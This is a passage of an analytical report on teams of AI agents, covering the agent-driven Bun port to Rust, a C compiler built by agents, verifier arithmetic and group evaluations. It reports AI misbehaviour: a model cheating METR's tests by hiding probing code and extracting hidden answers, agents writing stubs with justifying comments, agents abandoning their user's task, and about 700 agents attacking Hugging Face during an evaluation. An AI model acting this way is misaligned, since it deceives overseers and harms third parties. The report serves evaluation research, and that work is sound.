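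Only one of the three could carry out its instructions, so better programming could not have made all of them succeed. In several runs, Mythos 5's agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and keep the winner. The losers then abandoned the task their user had given them.

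## A large code base ported by agents and checked by tests

In May 2026, up to 64 agents at a time rewrote Bun, a 535,496-line program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in Rust. Unlike the agents that built the fantasy game, they could check their work against existing automatic tests. Jarred Sumner, who ran the project as its only engineer, describes it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). After 11 days the new version passed the whole test suite.

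Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so his account is partly a company's description of its own product.

The old version was written in Zig, where programmers must make sure that the program frees each piece of memory exactly once. Mistakes in doing this had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) rejects code that uses memory after freeing it. The compiler therefore served as an extra verifier, but about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where it can't guarantee that the code never uses freed memory.

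### Dividing the work

Before the agents translated anything, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table. Every later agent followed both documents, so agents could write code that fitted together without messaging each other. The pairs of agents in CooperBench had to settle such questions by message and often left them unsettled.

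About 50 workflows did the rest. Each workflow was a scripted loop that gave tasks from a list to agents with fixed roles. Typically, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. At the busiest times, 16 of these groups of four worked across four separate copies of the repository.

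In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection, which the library does a moment after the call. By then Rust would already have freed the memory involved, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer found the mistake.

The agents first tried the method on three files, then translated all 1,448. None of the resulting code worked yet. After some reorganisation, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, or one for every 33 lines of the original (own arithmetic). At roughly that rate, the product rule gives practically no chance of an error-free program, so the port's success depended almost entirely on finding and repairing the errors.

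A workflow sorted the compiler errors by part of the program and divided them among the agents. Once the program compiled, the agents got its simple commands to run, then worked through the failing tests. On the first complete run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 still failed. After another day and a half, all the tests passed on Linux, but Windows took longer.

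On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that the agents skipped or deleted none of the tests, and he personally confirmed that they were running.

The computation before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That figure leaves out the engineer's time and everything done since the merge. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the rewrite by hand. A commenter in the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* objects that a traditional rewrite would have produced natural Rust code, whereas the agents' version still follows the structure of the Zig code and needs more work.

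### What went wrong and what the engineer changed

About two minutes after the agents started on the full set of files, one of them ran a Git command that sets aside all unfinished changes in the folder. Another agent restored the changes, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. The agents were disrupting each other's work because they shared the folder. Giving each agent its own copy of the repository would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents among the four copies.

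Later, he told the agents to get every part of the program to compile. Some of them replaced functions that caused errors with stubs, placeholders that compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

In both cases he changed the instructions and let the agents redo the work, which was his general policy. He spent most of the 11 days reading their output and adjusting the loops. Shared mistakes make votes among copies of a model less useful, but they can be an advantage here. If many agents make the same mistake for the same reason, one new instruction can prevent it in hundreds of files.

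### Defects that the tests missed

Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port but not after it), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an "assert" check, but the Rust equivalent that the agents chose is removed from the version users get, along with the code inside it. As a result, a feature that updates web pages during editing sometimes broke for users, although it worked in the developers' own builds.

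In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original code used 2,048. This lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that only very large projects exceed.

If each of the 972 failing test files had failed because of a different error, the tests caught 972 of 991 known errors, or 98% (own arithmetic). The true share could be quite different, since one error can make many files fail and nobody knows how many regressions remain.

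Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the new version of Bun since June. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed this by finding Bun's unreleased version number in his copy of Claude Code. The cloud company Prisma tested the new version for two faults it had met in the old one. A memory leak had taken the old version past 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds of a test, while the new one stayed near 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds. The other fault, in which a pool of database connections froze when a paused machine resumed, didn't recur either.

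The first stable release followed in August. Two weeks later, the release notes *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed at least five regressions in it. One made the program exit before a network connection was ready, and another kept it from finding some addresses on private networks. The port may not have caused them, because all five concern compatibility with Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, and the August release had also changed a lot in that area. The announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026), reports that the release passed 1,517 more of Node.js's own tests than before.

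An unofficial changelog, *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), counts 36 security problems that the developers fixed in the week of the merge. It isn't clear how many of them were already in the Zig version.

### The arithmetic of checking and retrying

Suppose an agent does a step correctly with probability p. A verifier checks each result, and the agent tries again until one passes. The verifier catches a share d of the wrong results and, for now, rejects no right ones.

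With p = 0.9 and d = 0.9, 1,000 attempts contain 900 right results and 100 wrong ones. The verifier accepts all 900 right results and 10 of the wrong ones, so an accepted result is right in 900 of 910 cases, or 98.9%. In general, it is right with probability

p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

The number of attempts doesn't affect this probability as long as every attempt has the same p and d, because the mix of right and wrong results is the same in each round.

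A verifier may also reject a share f of the right results. Each attempt then passes with probability

a = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d),

an accepted result is right with probability p(1 − f)/a, and the agent needs 1/a attempts on average. For the job of 20 steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, this gives (own arithmetic):

| Wrong results caught (d) | Right results rejected (f) | Accepted step is right | All 20 steps are right | Average attempts for the job |
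|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 90% | 12% | 20 |
| 90% | 0% | 98.9% | 80% | 22 |
| 99% | 0% | 99.9% | 98% | 22 |
| 90% | 20% | 98.6% | 76% | 27 |
| 90% | 50% | 97.8% | 64% | 43 |
| 99% | 50% | 99.8% | 96% | 44 |

Voting among three attempts at every step took 60 attempts in total and completed the same job 57% of the time. Using a verifier that misses one in ten wrong results completed it more often with 22 attempts, although running the checks also takes resources.

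False rejections mainly slow the work down. A verifier that rejects half of all correct results but catches 99% of wrong ones is more reliable than one that accepts every correct result but catches only 90% of wrong ones. The stricter verifier needs about twice as many attempts.

Checking each step is also much better than checking only the finished job. If a verifier with d = 0.9 checks only complete runs, 12% of which are right, then 58% of the runs it accepts are right. The agent needs almost five full runs on average, or about 96 steps, to get one accepted (own arithmetic).

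Bun's reviewers were all copies of one model, so the second reviewer may have missed many of the same errors as the first, as happened with the later checks on the financial reports. Compilers and tests probably miss different errors than a reviewing model does, which is a reason to combine them. Sumner didn't measure how many errors each kind of check caught, and there was no second port, done without reviewers, to compare with.

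### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published an experiment with much less supervision. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C from scratch, without access to the internet.

| | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at one time | About 64 | 16 |
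| Model | Claude Fable 5 (pre-release) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Duration | 11 days | Two weeks |
| Cost of computation | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Lines of code | About 1,009,000 added | About 100,000 |
| Choice of tasks | Scripted loops, adjusted by the engineer | Each agent chose its own |
| Test results | All passed | 99% on most compiler test suites |

The team had no orchestrator, and the agents had almost no way to communicate. To claim a task, an agent wrote a file with the task's name into a shared folder. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, Git forced it to pick another. When an agent finished, a new one started in a fresh session. This happened nearly 2,000 times. Each new agent had to work out what to do next from notes and test results.

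Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because the agents would work on whatever would pass them. Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones. He added stricter automatic checks on every change, but new features and fixes still often broke something.

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the agents could easily divide the work by each taking a different test. Dividing it became hard when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. This was a single pass-or-fail task, so all 16 agents ran into the same error, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

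Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. The agents found different errors by testing different selections.

The product rule shows why smaller selections are more informative. Suppose a kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. If it compiles all 1,000, the kernel works about once in 23,000 attempts, and a failure gives almost no information about where the errors are. If it compiles only 50, the kernel works 61% of the time, and each success suggests that those 50 files were compiled correctly (own arithmetic). Some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had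 to search for faulty pairs.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor, as well as several large programs. It could not yet replace an ordinary compiler, because some projects didn't compile and the programs it produced were slower than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and, as Willison reports, compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

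When Linux starts on ordinary PC processors, the code for one step must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes for this step, so it passes the step to GCC instead. Carlini calls this cheating, and a test that only checked whether Linux starts would not detect it.

### Why porting suits this method

Deciding what a new program should do is often harder than writing it. In a port, the old program already shows what the new one should do. If a test fails, or if two agents disagree about what a function should return, the agents can read the original code or run it. Bun's developers had also written its tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests could check both versions. A team also doesn't have to compare the text of two programs, as MAKER's vote counter would, because programs written in completely different ways can pass the same test.

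The old structure also provided a way to divide the work. Each Rust file was modeled on a Zig file, and the agents left the connections between files mostly unchanged. Most design decisions that several agents would otherwise have had to make together therefore came from the original. Sumner chose this literal translation and postponed improvements until after the release.

A port copies the old program's mistakes as well, and tests that accept the old behaviour won't reveal them. When the limit on file names fell to 270,272, large projects also ran into a bug that the agents had copied from the Zig version. The old version would have written data past the end of a list, while the new one stopped with an error message.

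### Steps that an agent cannot do

The check-and-retry formula assumes every attempt is equally likely to succeed. As with votes, the result changes if some steps are much harder than others.

Suppose an agent always succeeds on 90% of steps and can never do the other 10%, and each wrong result has a 10% chance of passing the tests. The agent retries each impossible step until a wrong result passes, which takes ten attempts on average. The 20-step job therefore succeeds only if none of its steps is impossible, which happens 12% of the time, the same success rate as with no check at all (own arithmetic). Someone who looked only at first attempts would measure p = 0.9 and d = 0.9, as before, and expect the job to succeed 80% of the time.

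Limiting the number of attempts helps by making failures visible. With at most three attempts per step, the job still succeeds only 12% of the time, but only 10% of jobs end with an undetected error. In the other 78%, at least one step remains unfinished and someone can look at it (own arithmetic). Without a limit, 88% of jobs would end with an undetected error.

If the tests can't detect a certain kind of error, the first wrong result passes and there is no retry, so allowing more attempts doesn't help. Only a different check can catch the error, such as the random inputs that Bun's developers have fed to its parsers (the parts that read code and data files) since the merge. By July, 100 billion of these trials had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

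### Tests that are themselves wrong

OpenAI examined two well-known sets of programming tasks and found many faulty tests. Both sets are built from real changes to public software and use tests to check whether a model's version of each change is correct. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

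They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one test looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so these percentages don't apply to the whole set of 500. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of that set (own arithmetic).

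The formula understates the harm from false rejections of this kind because they are concentrated in certain tasks. A test that requires an unmentioned name rejects almost every correct solution to its task, however often the agent tries, whereas an f of 16% on every task would mean only about a fifth more attempts. The solutions that do pass may come from a model that has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's later release notes.

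OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, and later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests accept incomplete solutions. Human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents supervised by humans considered it the main problem in 4.1%. So even reviewers looking for gaps in the tests often disagreed about where they were.

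### Passing the test without doing the task

The wrong results described so far passed by accident, but an agent can also look for ways to cheat. METR (2026) found such cheating when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed what the secret tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup.

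The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how these runs are scored:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

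The share of wrong results that a verifier catches therefore depends on the model being checked as well as on the verifier. A test suite may catch 99% of one model's accidental mistakes but far fewer of the wrong results from a model that searches for gaps in the tests. Switching to a more capable model may raise p, the chance that an attempt is correct, but lower d, the share of wrong results caught. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.95 but d drops from 0.99 to 0.9, a 20-step job with retries succeeds 90% of the time instead of 98% (own arithmetic).

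METR believes the wording of a task affects how often a model cheats, and Bun's agents began writing stubs when their goal was to make the code compile. The reviewers' new rule stopped this, but it worked because the agents had left long comments that revealed the workarounds. METR warns that if later models show less misbehaviour, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

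## Forty-five agents searching for software vulnerabilities

A search for vulnerabilities (faults in software that an attacker could exploit) is useful each time any agent finds one, whereas a port is finished only when every part works. Anthropic usually assigns separate agents to separate pieces of code. In August 2026 it compared this method with a group of 45 agents that could communicate. The group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21.

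The 45 agents had identical instructions to search 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and another agent, the arbiter, decided which were valid and new. The independent agents searched assigned sections of the projects' core code. Both methods used the model Mythos Preview.

### Why this was not a tenfold gain

The group also used more computation, 27 million tokens compared with 6.5 million. And roughly half of its finds were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had no instructions to look. The table assumes that all 21 independent finds were in core code (own arithmetic):

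| | Group of 45 | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens per vulnerability | 102,000 | 310,000 |
| Vulnerabilities in core code | about 133 | 21 |
| All tokens divided by core vulnerabilities | about 203,000 | 310,000 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in core code, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The group found new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 32 in core code. If discoveries occur at random, a method that found 21 could easily have found between 13 and 32 (own arithmetic).

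But the last row counts all the group's tokens, including those it used on other code. If the group used half its tokens on other code, it needed only a third as many tokens per core vulnerability as the independent agents. Anthropic doesn't report the split, so the experiment doesn't rule out a real advantage for the group.

The comparison also can't show what caused such an advantage, because the two methods differed in several ways. The group could choose where to search, ran for longer and had a forum. Its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. Anthropic predicts that specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search. The choice of model mattered too, since a group using Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

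The two methods had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, and Anthropic calls them largely complementary. However, the independent agents found just 21 vulnerabilities, so the overlap could not have been larger than that. The group found 57% of those 21, and adding the other nine would raise its total by only 3%.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities the core code contained. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. If the independent agents' 21 finds were a fair sample, the group's 133 were about 57% of all core vulnerabilities, for a total of about 233 (own arithmetic). The true number is probably higher, because both methods are likely to find the easy ones first.

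### When a goal has several stages

An agent can often find a fault in one piece of code without help. Communication should matter more when a goal has several stages, because one agent's success can become another's starting point. The derivation and figures below are this report's own arithmetic.

Suppose a goal has m stages, and an agent clears each one with probability p, given that the earlier stages are cleared. Each of n agents gets one try per stage. An agent working alone reaches the end with probability p^m. By the at-least-one formula, at least one of n separate agents does so with probability

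1 − (1 − p^m)^n.

Now suppose that once one agent clears a stage, it is cleared for all of them. The group gets stuck at a stage only if all n agents fail there, so it clears the stage with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. To reach the end, it has to do this m times, which has probability

(1 − (1 − p)^n)^m.

With 45 agents and p = 0.1, the formulas give:

| Stages | Separate agents | Agents that share each success |
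|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 36% | 98% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 97% |

Sharing makes no difference when there is only one stage, which fits the similar cost per find in core code, but it raises the chance of success more than 200-fold when there are four.

Part of this increase comes from extra attempts. Nine out of ten separate agents fail at the first stage and stop, so the 45 make only about 50 attempts, while the sharing group makes 180. But even with 162 separate agents, which would make about 180 attempts, the combined chance of success would be only 1.6%.

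A single agent could do as well as the group if it were allowed to keep trying. An agent that made 180 attempts in a row and kept every stage it cleared would fail only about once in 100,000 runs. The gain in the table therefore comes from keeping partial progress. The group would be faster, since it needs four rounds while the single agent needs 40 attempts on average.

This comparison assumes that an agent's fortieth attempt is as good as its first, but agents tend to get stuck. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a program for a programming contest, and the agents' edits shrank from around 100 lines to a few as their sessions grew longer. A single stalled agent that continued for 30 more proposals raised its best score by 1.6%, while a new agent that started from the same best program without the old history raised it by 4.5% at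 about half the cost. A group of agents can provide such fresh attempts, but so can restarting a single agent.

### Three conditions for sharing to help

The agents must be able to tell a success from a failure. Suppose an agent mistakes 2% of its failures for successes, and the group continues from a randomly chosen reported success. At p = 0.1, about 15% of the reported successes are false, and the chance of clearing all four stages drops from 97% to 51% (own arithmetic).

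*Learning to Share* (2026) describes this problem in teams that work in parallel. When the teams shared every intermediate step, they finished sooner, but their accuracy could suffer because some steps were misleading. Sharing only selected steps made them faster and more successful than teams without a shared memory, especially on the hardest tasks.

Agents must also be able to pass their successes on to one another. A working tool or a proved lemma is easy to hand over, but a good sense of where to look may not be. If each of the three handovers between four stages works 90% of the time, the chance of success drops from 97% to 70% (own arithmetic).

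The third condition is that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model often fail on the same items, as votes on factual questions show, and sharing can't help with a stage that no copy can clear. In the next table, some stages defeat every copy, while the others are easier, so that an agent still clears 10% of stages on average (own arithmetic):

| Share of stages that defeat every copy | Separate agents | Agents that share each success |
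|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.45% | 64% |
| 30% | 0.45% | 24% |
| 50% | 0.43% | 6% |

Someone who measured only the average success rate per stage would get 10% in every row and couldn't tell which row applied. Adding more copies of the model doesn't help much. If 30% of stages are impossible for it, the chance that all four stages are possible is 0.7^4, or 24%, and no number of copies can raise the success rate above that. Adding a different model might, if it can clear some of the stages the first one can't.

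### Controlled tests of sharing

The formulas predict that sharing helps most where single agents rarely succeed. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 automatically scored tasks, including formal proofs, fast code for graphics processors and a cybersecurity exercise. Every agent used the open model Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours. Each team had ten agents that shared a forum and had no assigned roles.

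On 8 of the 12 tasks, a team of ten scored higher on average than the best of ten separate agents. On a task that involved sorting the nodes of a network into classes, the team averaged 79.0 points out of 100, compared with 69.1 for the best separate agent. Both used the same number of agents for the same time, so the difference came from what the agents shared. However, time is only a rough measure of computation, and the comparison did not fix the number of tokens.

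With 100 agents, the best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The largest gain was on turning a difficult mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, where the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. Wang and colleagues ran only ten teams per task, so each "best of ten" result comes from a single set of teams.

Ten teams of ten agents scored 8 to 30% higher than a single team of 100 on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried the larger team. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 also scored below the best of 100 agents working separately. Teams with a manager that assigned the work did worse than teams without one.

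Wang and colleagues explain the advantage of small teams with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σa_N,

where a_N is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. In the network task, separate agents had μ = 52.1 and σ = 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. Teams of ten had μ = 79.0 and σ = 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1 (own arithmetic). A single large team is only one attempt, so it gains nothing from picking the best.

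For 9 of the 12 tasks, the model correctly predicted whether ten teams would beat 100 separate agents, but it was often far off on the size of the difference. For one of the graphics-processor tasks, it predicted a gain of 0.8%, but the measured gain was 39.8%.

Tan and colleagues compared four communicating agents with four separate ones at equal cost. On one optimisation problem, the communicating agents were 13% ahead before their first restart, but on the programming contest they were slightly behind. Both groups eventually stopped improving. Restarting a stalled team from its best program and discarding the rest of its work raised its score by 9.2%, compared with 1.4% when the team continued without a restart. Tan and colleagues ran each arrangement only three times per task, and the gains after a restart varied widely.

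In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents write programs and prove them correct. One experiment tested whether it was better to give all the model calls to a single system, whose agents share their progress, or to split them between two separate copies. The single system was better up to about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked through a problem in sequence, two copies were better after only about 22 calls. Sharing progress can therefore keep additional calls to a single system useful for much longer.

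### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

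The incident suggests that sharing can also matter outside a planned comparison. METR concludes that the group achieved several intermediate results that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson likewise writes that agents used each other's finds and might have failed without them.

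It is uncertain how much sharing helped, because METR had no comparable group of isolated agents. METR notes that only further experiments or closer study could show how difficult the results were to achieve. It also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The group had not reached its main goal by the end of the period METR examined.

METR's investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The records omit a small part of the activity. They support the view that shared finds helped some agents, but they can't provide a value for p or a success rate to compare with the staged formula.

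### What a test of one agent can miss

Testing single agents may greatly underestimate what a group can do if its members can combine partial successes. In the four-stage example, a single agent reaches the end once in 10,000 attempts. A test with 300 runs would have a 97% chance of recording no success (own arithmetic), and the developer might conclude that agents could not reach the goal. But 45 agents that share their successes would reach it 97% of the time.

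Scoring each stage separately would reveal more. If the evaluator started some of the 300 runs from the second, third or fourth stage, they would find a success rate of about 10% at each stage. That would be a warning that a group might succeed, but only a test with a real group can show whether agents recognise and use each other's successes.

Anderson argues that current evaluations do not measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. He found only two exceptions in the documents that developers publish with new models. One is Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses in a simulation. The other is a set of basic group tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

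Anthropic tested two arrangements. In one, five or ten equal agents work on the same task and send each other messages, while one of them coordinates the work and submits the answer. In the other, a lead agent creates any number of helpers and gives each one instructions.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the team of ten answered 93.6% of questions correctly, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. It made about a third fewer errors (own arithmetic). By Anthropic's measure, the team was also 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens, but it cost more. Each member had a limit of one million tokens, so the team had the same total limit.

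On ProgramBench, an agent gets a finished program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way. A team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent needed, but used more tokens. The lead agent with helpers eventually scored highest.

Anthropic estimated the teams' speeds rather than timing them. It calculated each agent's working time from the number of tokens and the time its tools took, then used the slowest agent's time for the whole team. Unless waiting for a message counts as tool time, this leaves out the time agents spend waiting for each other, so the teams may have been slower in practice. Anthropic also used a pre-release version of the model and says the scores are useful only for comparing the arrangements with each other.

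These tests cover web search and programming, and the card's section on groups has no test of dangerous abilities, so the group results can't be used to adjust a low-risk result for a single agent. The 3.1-point gain on BrowseComp is weak evidence of how much a group would help with a goal that has several difficult stages, because the single agent already succeeded about 90% of the time and had little room to improve.

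A group evaluation may also need to measure how agents influence each other. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) presents tests of whether agents can persuade, deceive or coerce other agents. The results depended heavily on the situation and on which models interacted, so a test of one group may not predict how another will behave. It is also hard to separate what an agent intended from what it tried and what effect it had.

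### More agents or just more computation

A group test can also overestimate the value of communication if the group does more work. Tran and Kiela raised this problem with their equal-budget comparison, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found it in nine studies of teams.

Many studies compare a team with a single answer from one model. A fairer baseline is a vote among several answers from the same model. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat the single answer, it did no better than repeated answers. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines with repeated answers or a matched budget, and they were less accurate in eight of the nine studies.

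Data from Choi and colleagues (2025), one of the nine studies, illustrate the difference. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7%. The debate began with those same five answers, so the discussion made the result worse. Comparing the debate only with a single answer would wrongly suggest that communication helped.

Like Tran and Kiela, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses the data processing inequality, in this case to show that messages add no information if all agents start with the same evidence. Messages can add a great deal if the agents' evidence differs. For example, suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. They need all three results to answer, because knowing only one or two is no better than guessing.

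Having different evidence is not enough, though, as Anthropic's hidden-profile test showed. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, agents running an open model debated four-option questions, and each agent had only part of the evidence. They did worse than random guessing.

Agents that search code read different files and see what happens when they run programs, so the inequality doesn't rule out a benefit from sharing what they find. The results on debates are weak evidence against sharing in a search for vulnerabilities, and the tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that it can help. But those tests did not keep the number of tokens equal, and in the equal-cost comparison by Tan and colleagues, communication improved results on one task and made them slightly worse on another.

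Anthropic could separate the effect of communication from that of extra computation by repeating its vulnerability search with 45 agents that have the same freedom to choose where to look and the same 27 million tokens, but no forum. A second comparison could give all the tokens to one agent that restarts whenever it gets stuck. If the group with the forum found more than both, the advantage would have to come from several agents sharing their work.
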